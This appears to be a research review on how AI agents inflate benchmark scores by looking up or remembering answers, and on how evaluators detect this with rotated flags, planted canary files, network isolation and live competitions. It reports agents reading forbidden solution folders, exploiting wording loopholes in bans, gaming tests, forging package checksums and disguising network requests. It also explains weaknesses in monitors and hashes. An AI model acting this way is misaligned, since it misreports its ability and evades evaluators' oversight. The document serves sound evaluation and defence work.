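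Modern flags can make coincidence practically impossible. According to rCTF's *Flag providers*, a documentation page for competition software, organizers can have the program append ten random characters to each team's flag. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible endings. Suppose an agent attempts a challenge 1,000 times, guesses three flags each time, and knows everything except the ending. The chance that it ever hits one particular old flag is

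1,000 × 3 × 1 / 16¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 370 million.

For a flag with 40 such characters, the chance is about 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁴.

The calculation only works if the flag is random. Many competition flags are phrases about the challenge with some letters replaced by digits, and a model might guess one from the theme. Successful guesses seem to be rare, since none of those that CAISI saw on Cybench worked.

### Changing the flag before testing an agent

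If a write-up has revealed a challenge's flag, the evaluator can replace the flag with a new random one before testing an agent, rebuild the task and check that no copy of the old flag remains in it. An agent that solves the challenge will find the new flag. If it submits the old one, and that flag was too random to guess, it must have either looked up the published answer during the run or remembered it from training.

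Changing a challenge's flag makes the old one wrong, so an agent can no longer pass by copying it from a write-up. On Cybench, this would have exposed the flags that GPT-5 copied from write-ups and kept them out of the score.

The harness has to save every submission for this to work. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three attempts per run, the default for Cybench. An agent could submit the old flag, learn that it is wrong, and get the new one by following the rest of the write-up. If the evaluator looks only at the final answer, that run will seem clean. rCTF avoids tipping off contestants by accepting another team's flag and recording the solve as cheated. An evaluator could likewise accept the old flag during the run and remove the pass afterwards.

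Evaluators can also detect leaks between runs by giving each run its own flag. If an agent submits a flag from an earlier run, the answer has leaked, perhaps through a shared folder or a page that an earlier agent posted.

Changing flags can also cause mistakes. r3pek (2021) explains in *How to unlock WalkThroughs* that the training site Hack The Box rotates its flags to keep usable ones off the open internet. In a thread on the site's forum, *flag problem is massive multimaster-fuse-remote*, users complain that the site rejected flags they got by breaking into machines themselves. picoCTF had a similar bug, which cut off any flag ending in "t" or "d" and affected about one version in thirteen. The organizers missed it despite testing several versions of each challenge by hand. An evaluator can avoid such errors by running the reference solution on every version and submitting the flag it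 finds.

### Lookup or memory

An agent that submits an old flag may have looked it up or remembered it. Asking the model for the flag without giving it any files or tools can show whether it remembers it. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this for reverse-engineering challenges, in which the solver has to work out what a compiled program does. Given only the descriptions, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 2 of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4 percent). No model reproduced a flag from NYU-CTF, a harder set of challenges.

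If a model can recite a flag in this test, memory is a plausible explanation for finding the same flag in a run. A failure to recite it is less informative, because the challenge's files might help the model remember the flag during the real run. The transcript can also help show where a flag came from. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning rather than in a tool's output. Human reviewers concluded that the agents had worked out 115 of them, recalled 9 and guessed 1, and that 1 had leaked from the run's context. They could not explain the remaining flag.

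If the agent had no internet access and no copy of the old flag in its sandbox, memory is the only likely source.

### Following the published method

Changing the flag does not stop an agent from reading a write-up and repeating the attack, as Sonnet 4.6 did with the doubled slash. The agent will then find the new flag, and its submission will look exactly like an honest one. Burket and colleagues point out the same weakness in picoCTF, where teams could still share their methods.

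Organizers can make a method harder to copy by changing more than the flag. The documentation for picoCTF's software gives the example of a buffer overflow, an attack that sends a program more data than it has set aside space for. If the size of that space differs between versions, an attack script written for one version fails on another. This stops a contestant who runs a copied script without understanding it, but a capable agent can read the script, measure the new size and change one number.

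Larger changes make it hard to keep the versions equally difficult. In a picoCTF challenge called ZOR, the program encrypted each message with a random key from 0 to 255. One of the 100 versions got the key 0, which leaves the message unencrypted, so the teams with that version only had to read the flag.

Honarvar and colleagues built Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites the code of a Python challenge without changing what the code does. It can rename variables, insert loops and functions that never run, add misleading comments, or obfuscate the whole program. The researchers used it to create 24 versions of each of 16 challenges, including the original. They tested nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs per version.

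Agents handled most single changes easily, solving 95 percent of runs with inserted conditionals and 94 percent with inserted functions. Combining four kinds of insertion lowered the rate to 64 percent, and renaming everything as well lowered it to 56 percent. With obfuscation, it fell to between 23 and 29 percent.

These drops are poor evidence of earlier lookup or memorization, because obfuscated code is harder for an honest solver too. The new versions also offer little protection against a published solution. Honarvar and colleagues confirmed that they were still solvable by running each challenge's reference solution, so a published script might work on them too. A rewritten program also yields the same flag as the original, because it does the same thing, unless the evaluator changes the flag separately.

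Benkraouda and colleagues renamed the challenges and paraphrased their descriptions without changing the programs. This removes the words that would lead an agent to a write-up or prompt a model to recall one. They reran each model only on challenges it had already solved. The solve rate fell by at most 5 points on picoCTF and by 8 to 30 points on NYU-CTF, where the largest drop was for GPT-5 after renaming.

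If memorized flags explained these results, the drop should have been larger on picoCTF, where models could recite some of the flags. A more likely cause is that agents solve the harder NYU-CTF challenges less reliably, so they fail more of them by chance the second time. Also rerunning the unchanged challenges would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

A more thorough approach is to generate a new vulnerability. In *AutoCTF*, Hulin, Davis and colleagues describe a system that automatically inserts exploitable bugs into programs to produce new challenges. A write-up for another challenge may still teach the general technique, but it can't reveal where the new bug is.

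### Flags that an agent can work out

A unique flag is also useless if the agent can compute it from something in its environment. Vykopal and colleagues generated each student's answers on the student's own computer, from an identifier such as an email address. They acknowledge that a student could have reverse-engineered the generator to get the answers. They thought this would be harder than doing the homework, but it may not be for a strong coding agent.

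picoCTF computed most of its flags from the version number and a secret. Anyone who obtained the secret could have produced the flag for every version. An evaluator who uses such a scheme therefore has to keep the secret and the generator outside the sandbox, along with any configuration file that contains the finished flag. Changing the flag would not have helped CAISI when its agents found one in such a file.

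The scorer can check a flag without holding it. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* describes how the company, which runs automated security tests, hides a random value in the system under attack. The software coordinating the test receives only the value's location and hash. It can check an answer by hashing it and comparing the result with the hash it received, but nobody can read the value from the hash.

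Hashing only protects values that are too long to guess. If an agent found the hash of an rCTF flag and knew everything except the ten random characters, it could try all 1.1 trillion possible endings. A single graphics card can make a billion guesses per second, so this would take about 18 minutes.

### Planting an answer

Changing a flag reveals when an agent uses an answer that is already public. Evaluators can also plant an answer to see whether an agent uses it. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding random values, called canary tokens, in places where an honest solver has no reason to look. If an agent reproduces one, it has reached something that was off limits, and the evaluator should not trust its score.

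For a capture-the-flag task, the planted value could be a false flag in a fake solution file. Submitting that flag would prove that the agent used the file, and the run would fail.

The location of a false flag matters because an honest agent that finds one may submit it in good faith, which could make its score too low. rCTF advises organizers to avoid fake flags altogether, since solvers waste time on them and learn nothing.

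### Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (August 2026) tested planted answers on all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They added an "admin" folder to each task, containing the task's real reference solution and hidden tests. A program recorded every time something read or changed these files. The scorer collected the record at the end, so detection did not depend on a person or a language model reading the transcript.

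Five agents attempted each task once at each of five levels of instruction. Of the 2,225 runs, 2,183 finished. At the first level, the prompt contained no warning. The second warned that the environment might have a vulnerability that allowed an unintended solution, and told the agent to avoid it. The third mentioned a possible information leak. The fourth told the agent not to access files with solutions or tests, and the fifth told it not to read the contents of the admin folder.

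The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed at least one planted file.

| Agent | No warning | General warning | Leak warning | No solution or test files | No admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
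| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Agents opened the tests more often than the solutions. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed some planted file in 30 of 87 runs and the solution in 22. The tests can be just as revealing, because on at least one task they included a complete working implementation.

For four of the agents, the general warning roughly halved the rate, and more specific instructions brought it close to zero. Finding zero cases in fewer than 90 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent.

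Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7 percent with no warning to 59.8 percent with the general one. With so few runs, the 12-point rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the fall that the other agents showed. Perhaps the warning led Gemini to look for the vulnerability. In one run, it considered whether using the planted solution would count as an exploit, decided that it was legitimate problem-solving, and copied the code.

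Telling Gemini not to access solutions or tests cut its rate from 52.3 to 7.0 percent, so Roth and colleagues' conclusion that increasingly explicit instructions failed to control it is too strong. The explicit ban on the folder worked less well, at 16.3 percent, though this difference could be chance. The ban named a folder without giving a reason, whereas the instruction before it described what the agent should not use.

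The researchers consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because evaluators usually don't know in advance what an agent might exploit. But an evaluator can forbid the use of solutions and tests without knowing where a leak is. The fourth level is therefore just as realistic for solution lookup, and it worked much better.

Agents also found gaps in the rules. GLM-5.2, which had been told not to read the folder, ran the planted scripts and then reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them. After the leak warning, Claude Opus 5 consulted the solution to a password-cracking task for its method, which it considered different from taking the answer. In a run with no warning, Opus 5 disclosed that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

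### Harder tasks and early access

For the runs with the general warning, Roth and colleagues grouped tasks by how long agents took to solve them legitimately and counted tasks that no agent solved as hard. Agents accessed the planted files more often on harder tasks, which agrees with Gui's finding on coding problems.

Half of the agents' first accesses to the folder came in the first quarter of the run, and most came in the first half. Agents often begin by listing the files around them, so many probably noticed the folder before they had seriously attempted the task. A reviewer who reads only the end of a transcript, where the agent writes its final answer, would miss most of these accesses.

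Both results depend heavily on one agent. Gemini accounted for 52 of the 113 runs with an access under the general warning, so the pooled figures may describe Gemini better than the other agents.

In an earlier study, *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents text-based puzzles and games with a hidden solution file or a bug they could exploit. Most models used these shortcuts more as the puzzles became harder, which supports the link to difficulty. Forbidding the shortcuts reduced their use but did not eliminate it, and telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference. When models kept their memory across a series of ten word games, a model that had opened the solution file once almost always did so again. An evaluator who lets an agent keep its memory between tasks can't treat those tasks as independent, because one discovery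 may affect all the later ones.

### What planted answers can show

If the file record in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench lists a file, something in the run opened it. But an agent that searches every file in its working folder for a word will also open the planted files, perhaps without noticing. In one run, Gemini described its reading of a test file as accidental, then used what it had found. An evaluator still has to read the transcript to tell whether the agent opened a file deliberately and whether doing so helped it pass.

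It is also unclear what agents that received no warning thought they were allowed to do. Roth and colleagues write that a README file in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains that the folder holds solutions and tests for validating the tasks. An agent that kept reading had good reason to suspect a mistake, but it had not broken a stated rule.

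The watchers detect access only to the planted files. If an agent finds a solution on the web or in a repository's history instead, the run counts as clean, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. These bounds apply only to the modified tasks. The ordinary version of Terminal-Bench has no admin folder, so the 34.5 percent rate for GPT-5.6 Sol does not estimate how often it looks up solutions in that version.

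The rates may be high partly because the answers were easy to find. An agent that lists its working folder and sees the solution can read it with one command, whereas an agent looking for a write-up has to decide to search, choose a query and recognize the right page. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* did not vary how well the files were hidden, so it can't show how much easy access raised the rates.

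One test in *ReplicationBench* (2025) made the answers even easier to see. Agents in this benchmark reproduce the results of astrophysics papers, and the developers normally mask the key numbers in the paper that the agent receives. When they left the numbers visible, the agents could hardly avoid seeing them, because the task required reading the paper. Some agents scored 15 to 20 percent higher, or more, by copying the numbers in violation of the prompt.

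A model's behaviour with one kind of bait does not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by gaming the tests. GLM-5.2 had accessed planted files the most often of the four, but it gamed the tests the least often. All four gamed the tests on at least 78 percent of the tasks, including models that had almost never opened the admin folder when told not to use solutions or tests.

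The bait may also stop working once it is well known. Roth and colleagues have published all 89 modified tasks and the transcripts so others can repeat the study, but future models may train on this material and learn that an "admin" folder full of solutions is a test. Evaluators who keep using the method will need to vary the names, locations and contents of the planted files.

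## Blocking access and running the same tasks again

On-site programming contests prevent lookup by limiting what contestants can access. At the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for example, teams use computers that connect to the judging system but not to the internet. The organizers install documentation for the programming languages, and teams can bring a limited amount of printed notes.

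Evaluators can restrict an agent in much the same way. If they have also tested it on the same tasks with open access, they can estimate score inflation from the drop in score.

### Isolating an agent

Evaluators usually can't cut an agent off from the internet completely, because the harness has to reach the model on its developer's servers. The strictest setups block every address except the model's. Others allow a few more sites, such as the registries from which programmers install packages.

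Telling agents in the prompt to stay offline is a poor substitute for blocking their network access. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and at first relied on the prompt to keep agents offline. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the developers' fix in 312 of 439 runs (71 percent), and then edited a file in 310 of those. Liu and Han discarded all the scores from these runs and blocked the network instead.

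Disguising the source of a task doesn't work well either. In *DoGBench* (2026), agents write documentation for software changes that real projects have already made and documented. An early version masked the projects' identities, but agents found the original change in 31 percent of runs. In another 6 percent, they copied from other agents' earlier runs, which they could access because the agents shared a host computer. *DoGBench* now starts every run in a fresh container and blocks all network access except to the model providers.

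Some harnesses also have web tools that run outside the sandbox, so blocking the sandbox's network doesn't affect them. Dan and colleagues switch these tools off separately in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Jain deletes the repository's history before the agent starts, creates a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original history for scoring. *BeyondSWE* (2026) removes only the commits made after the task's starting point. This is more realistic, because a real developer could read the earlier commits, and it would have preserved the old commit that helped an agent with the recurring bluemonday bug. It is also easier to get wrong, because later commits can remain in branches, tags and logs.

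*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a cruder rule that forbids the commands `git log` and `git show`. Where the researchers can't disable these commands, they mark any successful run that used one as a failure. This penalizes agents that read an old commit for legitimate reasons, and it misses agents that find the fix with another git command.

Different stages of a run need different network rules. Dan and colleagues open the network during setup and restrict it to the model's address while the agent works. They open it again for grading because 32 of their tasks download packages while the tests run. This doesn't help the agent, which has already stopped.

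Dan and colleagues also grade in a clean container. The harness saves the agent's code changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the task and runs the tests there. This mattered more once they had blocked the network, because some agents that couldn't download a package faked one. On three tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash altered the sandbox's store of downloaded packages or forged the checksums that verify them. Claude Opus 5 and an open-weight model called Inkling also forged a package version. All of these solutions passed in the agent's own sandbox and failed in the clean container, because the fake packages weren't part of the saved code changes. Without the second round of grading, some agents that were blocked from looking up solutions would have passed with fake packages instead. An agent can still put a fake package inside its code changes, so Dan and colleagues check the changes separately.

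### Future commits in SWE-bench

A history leak can easily go unnoticed, as one did in SWE-bench. The benchmark's developers had written code to hide later commits and believed it worked. In 2025, the user jacobkahn reported on the benchmark's public issue page that agents could still read those commits with ordinary git commands. In one run on the testing tool pytest, the agent noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

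The developers released new containers without the later commits, and Jain mentions further clean-up work in early 2026. The developers believed that the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs and that only recent models had begun to use it. The original report was based on a quick search that couldn't confirm how rare the problem was. SWE-bench publishes the transcripts of leaderboard entries, so outsiders could check the old results. CAISI gives this as a reason for evaluators to share transcripts.

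Repairing the published containers doesn't repair the copies that evaluators have already downloaded. Cursor still used containers from before the repair in its study. SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark with its own containers, had the same leak, and users reported it in 2025 and again in 2026.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs measured the effect of this second leak by itself. They ran each model five times on SWE-bench Pro's public containers and again with the same files but no later history. The agents had no internet access in either condition, so any systematic change in the score came from the history.

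| Model | Public containers | Later history removed | Drop in points | Tasks passed after displaying the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 | 5.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 | 0.65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 | 0.21% |

The last column counts only passes in which the agent displayed the exact commit that fixed the bug. For GPT-5.4, this count is larger than the drop, presumably because the model could solve some of those tasks without the fix. For Opus 4.6, the drop is larger than the count, probably because the model found other fixes in ways the count misses, for example by comparing its code with a later branch.

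Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4 points, more than any model in the table.

### Cursor's open and restricted runs

Jain's study for Cursor blocked both the history and most of the web. Cursor sells a coding agent and tested its own model, Composer 2.5, among others.

The study began with an AI agent auditing 731 SWE-bench Pro transcripts, one per task, from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning effort. The auditor saw the task and the transcript but not whether the run had passed, so the result couldn't influence its judgment. It found that 63 percent of successful runs had retrieved the fix. In 57 percent of all runs, Opus 4.8 found the merged change or the repaired file on the public web, and in 9 percent it searched the repository's history. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, so these figures could be somewhat too high or too low.

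A task's environment can prompt an agent to look for a published solution. One task from SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark covering several programming languages, concerned a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and became more inclined to search for the solution than to work one out.

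Jain then ran the tasks again with no repository history and no network access except to package registries.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, restricted | Drop in points | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 | under 1 |

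The restrictions also changed the rankings of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth.

Cursor had little to gain from reporting the largest SWE-bench Pro drop for its own model, which makes that result more credible. But it has an interest in Jain's broader recommendation to prefer benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench.

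The restricted scores may still count some looked-up solutions, because an agent can get a fix from a package registry, as o3 did in CAISI's tests. Jain calls the proxy that filters network access a "best-effort control". Evaluators could prevent such lookups with a copy of the registry that offers only packages published before the fix.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, released their revised version of SWE-bench Pro in October 2026. After finding that a frontier model had copied 351 reference fixes from GitHub, they disabled the network for all tasks and removed the fixes from the repositories' history.

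The researchers' locked protocol limits the network to the model's address and grades in a clean container. It prevented the contact with code-hosting sites that they had seen in 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs with an open network. It also blocked a request that Gemini had disguised as traffic to its own model.

These are the scores under the locked protocol. The hard tasks are 51 that at least two of five model families had failed.

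| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

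Scores with lookup blocked may be so high partly because Dan and colleagues also repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, many of which had rejected correct solutions or tested for behaviour that wasn't in the instructions. The scores therefore can't be compared with Jain's restricted scores on the original benchmark. Memory may also raise the scores, because the fixes were public before the models were released.

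Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of this benchmark's tasks without access to the fixes, so looking them up could inflate its score by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### What happened to the looked-up tasks

Both studies allow an estimate of how many lookup-assisted passes depended on the lookup. The table converts Jain's percentages into numbers of tasks out of 731.

| | Jain, Opus 4.8 | Dan and colleagues, unnamed model |
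|---|---|---|
| Lookup-assisted passes | About 401 | 351 |
| Passes lost with access blocked | About 103 | 114 |
| Share lost | 26% | 32% |

The two losses are measured slightly differently. Dan and colleagues checked what happened to the 351 tasks. Jain's figure is a net change over the whole benchmark, so it also includes tasks that Opus 4.8 failed in the open run and passed in the restricted one.

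In both cases, the agents could evidently solve most of the tasks they had looked up. Opus 4.8 solved about 74 percent of them, almost the same as its 73 percent on the whole benchmark, so it doesn't seem to have saved its lookups for the hardest problems. A web search takes one command, so an agent may try it before it knows whether a bug is difficult. Gui, by contrast, found that attempts were concentrated on hard problems.

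A rerun with access blocked still counts any fixes that the agent remembered from training, so it doesn't show how well the agent would do on a bug whose fix it had never seen.

Comparing runs with and without a lookup can give a very different impression from rerunning the same tasks with access blocked. In Liu and Han's discarded runs, agents that fetched the fix passed 96 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those that never used the network. As in the Qwen team's comparison of training runs, the gap doesn't measure score inflation, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

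### Chance differences between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much an agent's score varies by chance. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was picked.

An evaluator can estimate this noise from the share of tasks whose result changes when nothing else does. Call that share d, and the number of tasks n. Each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about

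√(d / n).

Liu and Han found that a median of 13 percent of results changed between identical runs on the 45 hardest tasks they used. On a larger set of easier tasks, 6 to 8 percent changed for one DeepSeek model. If 13 percent also changed on SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two runs' scores would be √(0.13 / 731), or 1.3 points. Chance alone could then move the difference by two standard errors, or 2.6 points, in either direction.

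Opus 4.8's 14.1-point drop is far too large for chance to explain. With 2.6 points of error either way, its net loss would be between 84 and 122 tasks, or 21 to 30 percent of the 401 looked-up tasks. Opus 4.6's drop of less than one point could mean no inflation or a few points of it.

Many of Jain's smaller drops on SWE-bench Multilingual, of about 1 to 5 points, are also uncertain individually. But all 18 combinations of model and effort scored lower under the restrictions, which would happen only about once in 260,000 times if the restrictions had no effect.

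Dan and colleagues' figure is probably too high, because they followed up only tasks that the model had passed. To correct for this, they would have to rerun the same 351 tasks with GitHub still open and count the failures. If the model looked up every fix again and passed 96 percent of the time, as Liu and Han's agents did, about 14 tasks would fail by chance. Blocking would then account for about 100 failed tasks, or 28 percent of the total, which is close to Jain's result.

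Counting changes in both directions over the whole benchmark is helpful. Dan and colleagues describe another repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose developers made this count for one model. With the leaks blocked, 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Two runs under identical conditions should produce roughly equal numbers of each change, so chance probably accounts for only about 15 of the 186 new failures.

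On small benchmarks, evaluators need many repeated runs. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build features in existing video games and tested five combinations of model and harness with the network open and closed. With the network open, four of the five retrieved the original game's source code, and all four scored higher than they did with the network closed. But the comparison covers only 23 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 4.3 points. A manual review found agents reusing the retrieved code directly, which is more convincing evidence than the scores.

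### When blocking removes useful tools

Blocking access can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to lookup, for example by breaking the harness. Liu and Han found that OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, downloads part of its search tool the first time an agent uses it. Without a network the download fails, so they installed the missing program in advance. They also dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests depend on a public web service. Other tasks include links to images or discussions that an offline agent can't open.

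Jain's data suggest that losing tools explains little of the large drops in score, because Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions. This isn't conclusive, because Opus 4.8 may also use the web more than Opus 4.6 does for ordinary work.

Blocking git commands seems to do little harm to a coding agent's performance. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained an agent with these commands blocked, then tested it with and without the block. After the final stage of training, the agent solved 61.4 percent of tasks with the commands blocked and 58.4 percent with them available. The three-point difference could be chance, or the agent may have done slightly worse with the commands available because it had trained without them.

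An evaluator could estimate how much losing tools lowers the agent's performance by running it with and without access on tasks that have no published solution. Any consistent drop on those tasks would have to come from the restrictions.

### Why lookup rates vary so much

Studies that gave agents web access report very different lookup rates.

| Study | Models | How often agents looked up solutions |
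|---|---|---|
| Jain | Opus 4.8 | 63% of successful runs |
| Dan and colleagues, original tasks | Unnamed frontier model | At least 351 of 731 tasks (48%) |
| Dan and colleagues, revised tasks | Opus 5 | At most 32 of 642 runs (5%), counting only code-hosting sites |
| Liu and Han | DeepSeek and Qwen | 312 of 439 runs (71%) |
| Liu and Han | Claude models | 4 of 445 runs (0.9%) |

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested whether instruction files help coding agents. The researchers left web access on and checked by hand for lookups. They found none, and fewer than 1 percent of the agents' tool calls used the web. One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than most models in the table.

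How often agents look up solutions clearly depends on the model. In Liu and Han's study, the rate for the other models was almost 80 times the rate for Claude. But Opus 4.8 looked up solutions constantly in Cursor's tests, so Liu and Han's result doesn't show that Claude models rarely do so.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the effect of the prompt by telling agents to inspect a file's history before editing it. This instruction would be sensible in ordinary programming, but on SWE-bench Pro's public containers, which already leaked solutions, it raised the score of Qwen3.6 27B from 51.4 to 66.8 percent. With the later history removed and no such instruction, the model scored 49.7 percent. Jain also saw more attempts to find solutions when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

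Differences in prompts and harnesses may explain why the studies disagree about Opus 4.6. Its score fell by almost 7 points when Gupta and colleagues removed the later history, but by less than 1 point when Jain removed the history and most of the web. Gupta and colleagues averaged five runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Their harness encourages models to use tools often, which may have led Opus 4.6 to explore the history more.

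Reasoning effort could be another factor, because an agent that works longer has more opportunities to search. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at maximum effort and between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lowest settings.

The tasks also differed between the two main studies. Dan and colleagues tested Opus 5 after correcting misleading instructions and faulty tests. An agent that can solve nearly every task has less reason to look for help than one facing instructions that contradict the tests. Nobody has run Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same tasks with the same prompt and harness, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. Evaluators therefore have to measure the lookup rate in their own setup, because a rate from a different setup is a poor guide.

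### When to leave some access open

Blocking all internet access is easiest to justify when agents can do the whole task offline. Some Terminal-Bench 2 tasks need the internet, so Gupta and colleagues left it on for that benchmark and disabled it for the bug-fixing benchmarks. Other tasks don't require web access, but agents would have it in real use. CAISI points out that full access can be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's ability.

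CAISI runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but in its security evaluations it lets agents install packages and visit specific approved sites. An allowlist can allow the legitimate uses that CAISI saw in its transcripts, such as installing software and consulting documentation, while blocking sites with write-ups.

The argument for allowing some access is stronger on security tasks because a score that is too low can also be misleading. If an agent fails to break into a server only because it couldn't install a standard tool, the evaluation will understate what it could do for a real attacker.

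Approving whole sites is difficult when a site hosts both legitimate material and solutions. GitHub, for example, hosts both the source code that CAISI lets agents download on CVE-Bench and the exploit code that CAISI forbids. Evaluators can put a copy of the source code in the sandbox and leave GitHub blocked. The problem is harder with search agents, because blocking a site such as Hugging Face can also remove pages they are supposed to find.

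CAISI plans to keep monitoring which sites agents try to reach so it can adjust its rules. It also recommends that benchmark developers specify what access agents should have, so that different evaluators test models under the same conditions. For SWE-bench Pro, Gupta and colleagues recommend either removing the later history before comparing models or reporting how much each model used it.

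## Testing agents on tasks with no published solution

Evaluators can choose tasks that have no published solutions yet, instead of blocking access to solutions. While a capture-the-flag competition is running, there are no write-ups to find, and the challenges are too new to be in a model's training data, so evaluators can let the agent search the web freely. If the agent does much better on old challenges than on live ones, published material may have helped it, through either lookup or memory.

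Contestants sometimes leak flags before an event ends, as one did five days into picoCTF's 2014 competition. Many events last only a weekend, which leaves less time for leaks.

### How CTFusion enters a live competition

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes software that lets several agents compete in the same live event. Each account in a competition appears as a team on the public scoreboard, so giving each agent its own account would add teams and distort the rankings. If the agents simply shared an account, a challenge that one of them had solved would appear as solved to the rest.

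CTFusion solves this with a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the competition's website. All the agents use one account, but the proxy keeps a separate record of what each has solved. The proxy submits the first correct flag for each challenge to the website and checks later answers from the other agents itself. The scoreboard shows only one extra team, which gets credit for each challenge once.

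Lee and colleagues entered five events in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and ScriptCTF. They tested three models in two harnesses built for security challenges, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each combination of model and harness had up to three attempts per challenge, at about $3 per attempt. For comparison, they ran the same combinations on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, an archive of competitions held between 2017 and 2023.

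| Model | Harness | Live events | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.66% | 19.44% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.11% | 14.44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.82% | 17.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.68% | 12.78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.11% | 12.22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.11% | 10.56% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

The live scores are low partly because the models are old. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent won a university competition in November 2025, solving 26 challenges while the best human team solved 24.

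### Why old challenges may be easier for agents

The gap between an agent's scores on old and live challenges can combine three effects:

gap = lookup + memory + difference in difficulty.

Looking up solutions probably explains little of CTFusion's eight-point gap, because neither harness had a search tool in this comparison. The agents might still have downloaded pages from the command line, as GPT-5 did in CAISI's tests.

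Memory is a more plausible explanation, because the developers of all three models give training cutoffs in 2024 or later, after the archived competitions had ended. In a further test on the archive, Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. With D-CIPHER, their solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Memory could explain the drop, but the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge, and some of the drop could be chance.

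Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that the website CTFtime assigns to competitions based on participation, results and votes. The live events had a higher average weight (39.6 against 31.6), which suggests that they were somewhat harder, but two heavily weighted events account for this difference. The medians are almost equal, at 24.7 and 24.8.

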